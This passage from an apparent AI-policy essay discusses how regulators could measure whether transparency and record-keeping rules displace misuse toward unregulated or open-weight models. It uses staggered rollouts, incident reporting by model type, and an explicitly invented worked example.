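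Defence works less well against harms that software updates cannot prevent. Intimate deepfakes are one example, and help afterwards does not undo the humiliation. Biological defences such as vaccines and stockpiles may take longer to build than the few months that open models need to catch up. For such harms, a restriction can be worth keeping even if it displaces some users, because the delay it provides is harder to replace.

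### How a regulator could measure displacement

Regulators could measure how much displacement a transparency rule causes if they started recording model use before the rule applied. The EU's logging duty for high-risk systems starts on 2 December 2027, so the Commission has a year to record which models employers, banks and public bodies use. Ideally, the baseline for any rule should begin before the rule is announced, because people respond to the announcement, as Civitai's users did when they copied files ahead of the ban.

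Introducing a rule in stages would help separate its effect from other changes, such as the release of a better open model. Suppose a provider must start keeping records of conversations. A regulator lets it start with a random half of its customers in March and add the rest in June, and the provider tells each group when its records begin. By June, 12% of accounts with earlier misuse warnings have become inactive in the first group, compared with 9% in the second. The difference suggests that the record-keeping drove away three in every 100 such users. If there were 1,000 of them, *D* would be 30 once the rule covered everyone.

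With staggering, a wrongdoer in the first group can switch to an account in the second, just as customers can switch to a rival with a later deadline. The provider would then overestimate how many people leave. Short stages and identity checks would limit this. Staggering publication duties by region would achieve little, since a developer usually publishes one safety framework for everyone.

Usage shares can show which models people move to, but total usage hides the few risky users, who matter most. A regulator would learn more from the share of requests that a hosting company flags as dangerous, measured the same way before and after the rule. Panels of volunteers' devices could cover models run locally, as browsing panels did for adult websites. But criminals are unlikely to volunteer, so a panel would mostly describe ordinary users.

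Incident reports could fill that gap if they recorded whether the model involved was closed, hosted open-weight, locally run, resold or unknown. Developers see only what happens on their own services, so police, cyber agencies and breached companies would have to record the same categories.

The invented figures below show how a regulator could use such reports. They are counts of AI-assisted incidents during a year before a rule and a year after it, in a country that adopts the rule and a similar country that does not.

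| Type of model | With the rule, before | With the rule, after | Without the rule, before | Without the rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Unregulated | 50 | 65 | 50 | 55 |

Incidents with unregulated models rose by 15 where the rule applied and by 5 where it did not, so the rule may have added 10. It may also have prevented 30 incidents with regulated models. If all incidents are equally harmful, the 10 added incidents correspond to *L·D·u* in the earlier formula, and the 30 prevented incidents to the two terms that reduce harm. The regulator can therefore estimate a net reduction of 20 incidents without knowing the leakage rate.

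An increase of 10 incidents could easily be chance, because random variation in the four unregulated figures has a standard deviation of about 15. With ten times as many incidents in every cell, the increase would be 100 and the standard deviation about 47, which would be reasonably good evidence. Several countries would probably have to pool their reports to get that many incidents.

Investigators also often can't identify the model, and they may fail more often with open-weight models because no provider has a record. A rule that moved criminals to these models could appear to reduce AI-assisted crime when it had only made the AI harder to identify, so the data need an "unknown" category. If, after the rule took effect, that category grew in the country that adopted it but not in the other, the regulator should suspect displacement even if the count for unregulated models had not changed.
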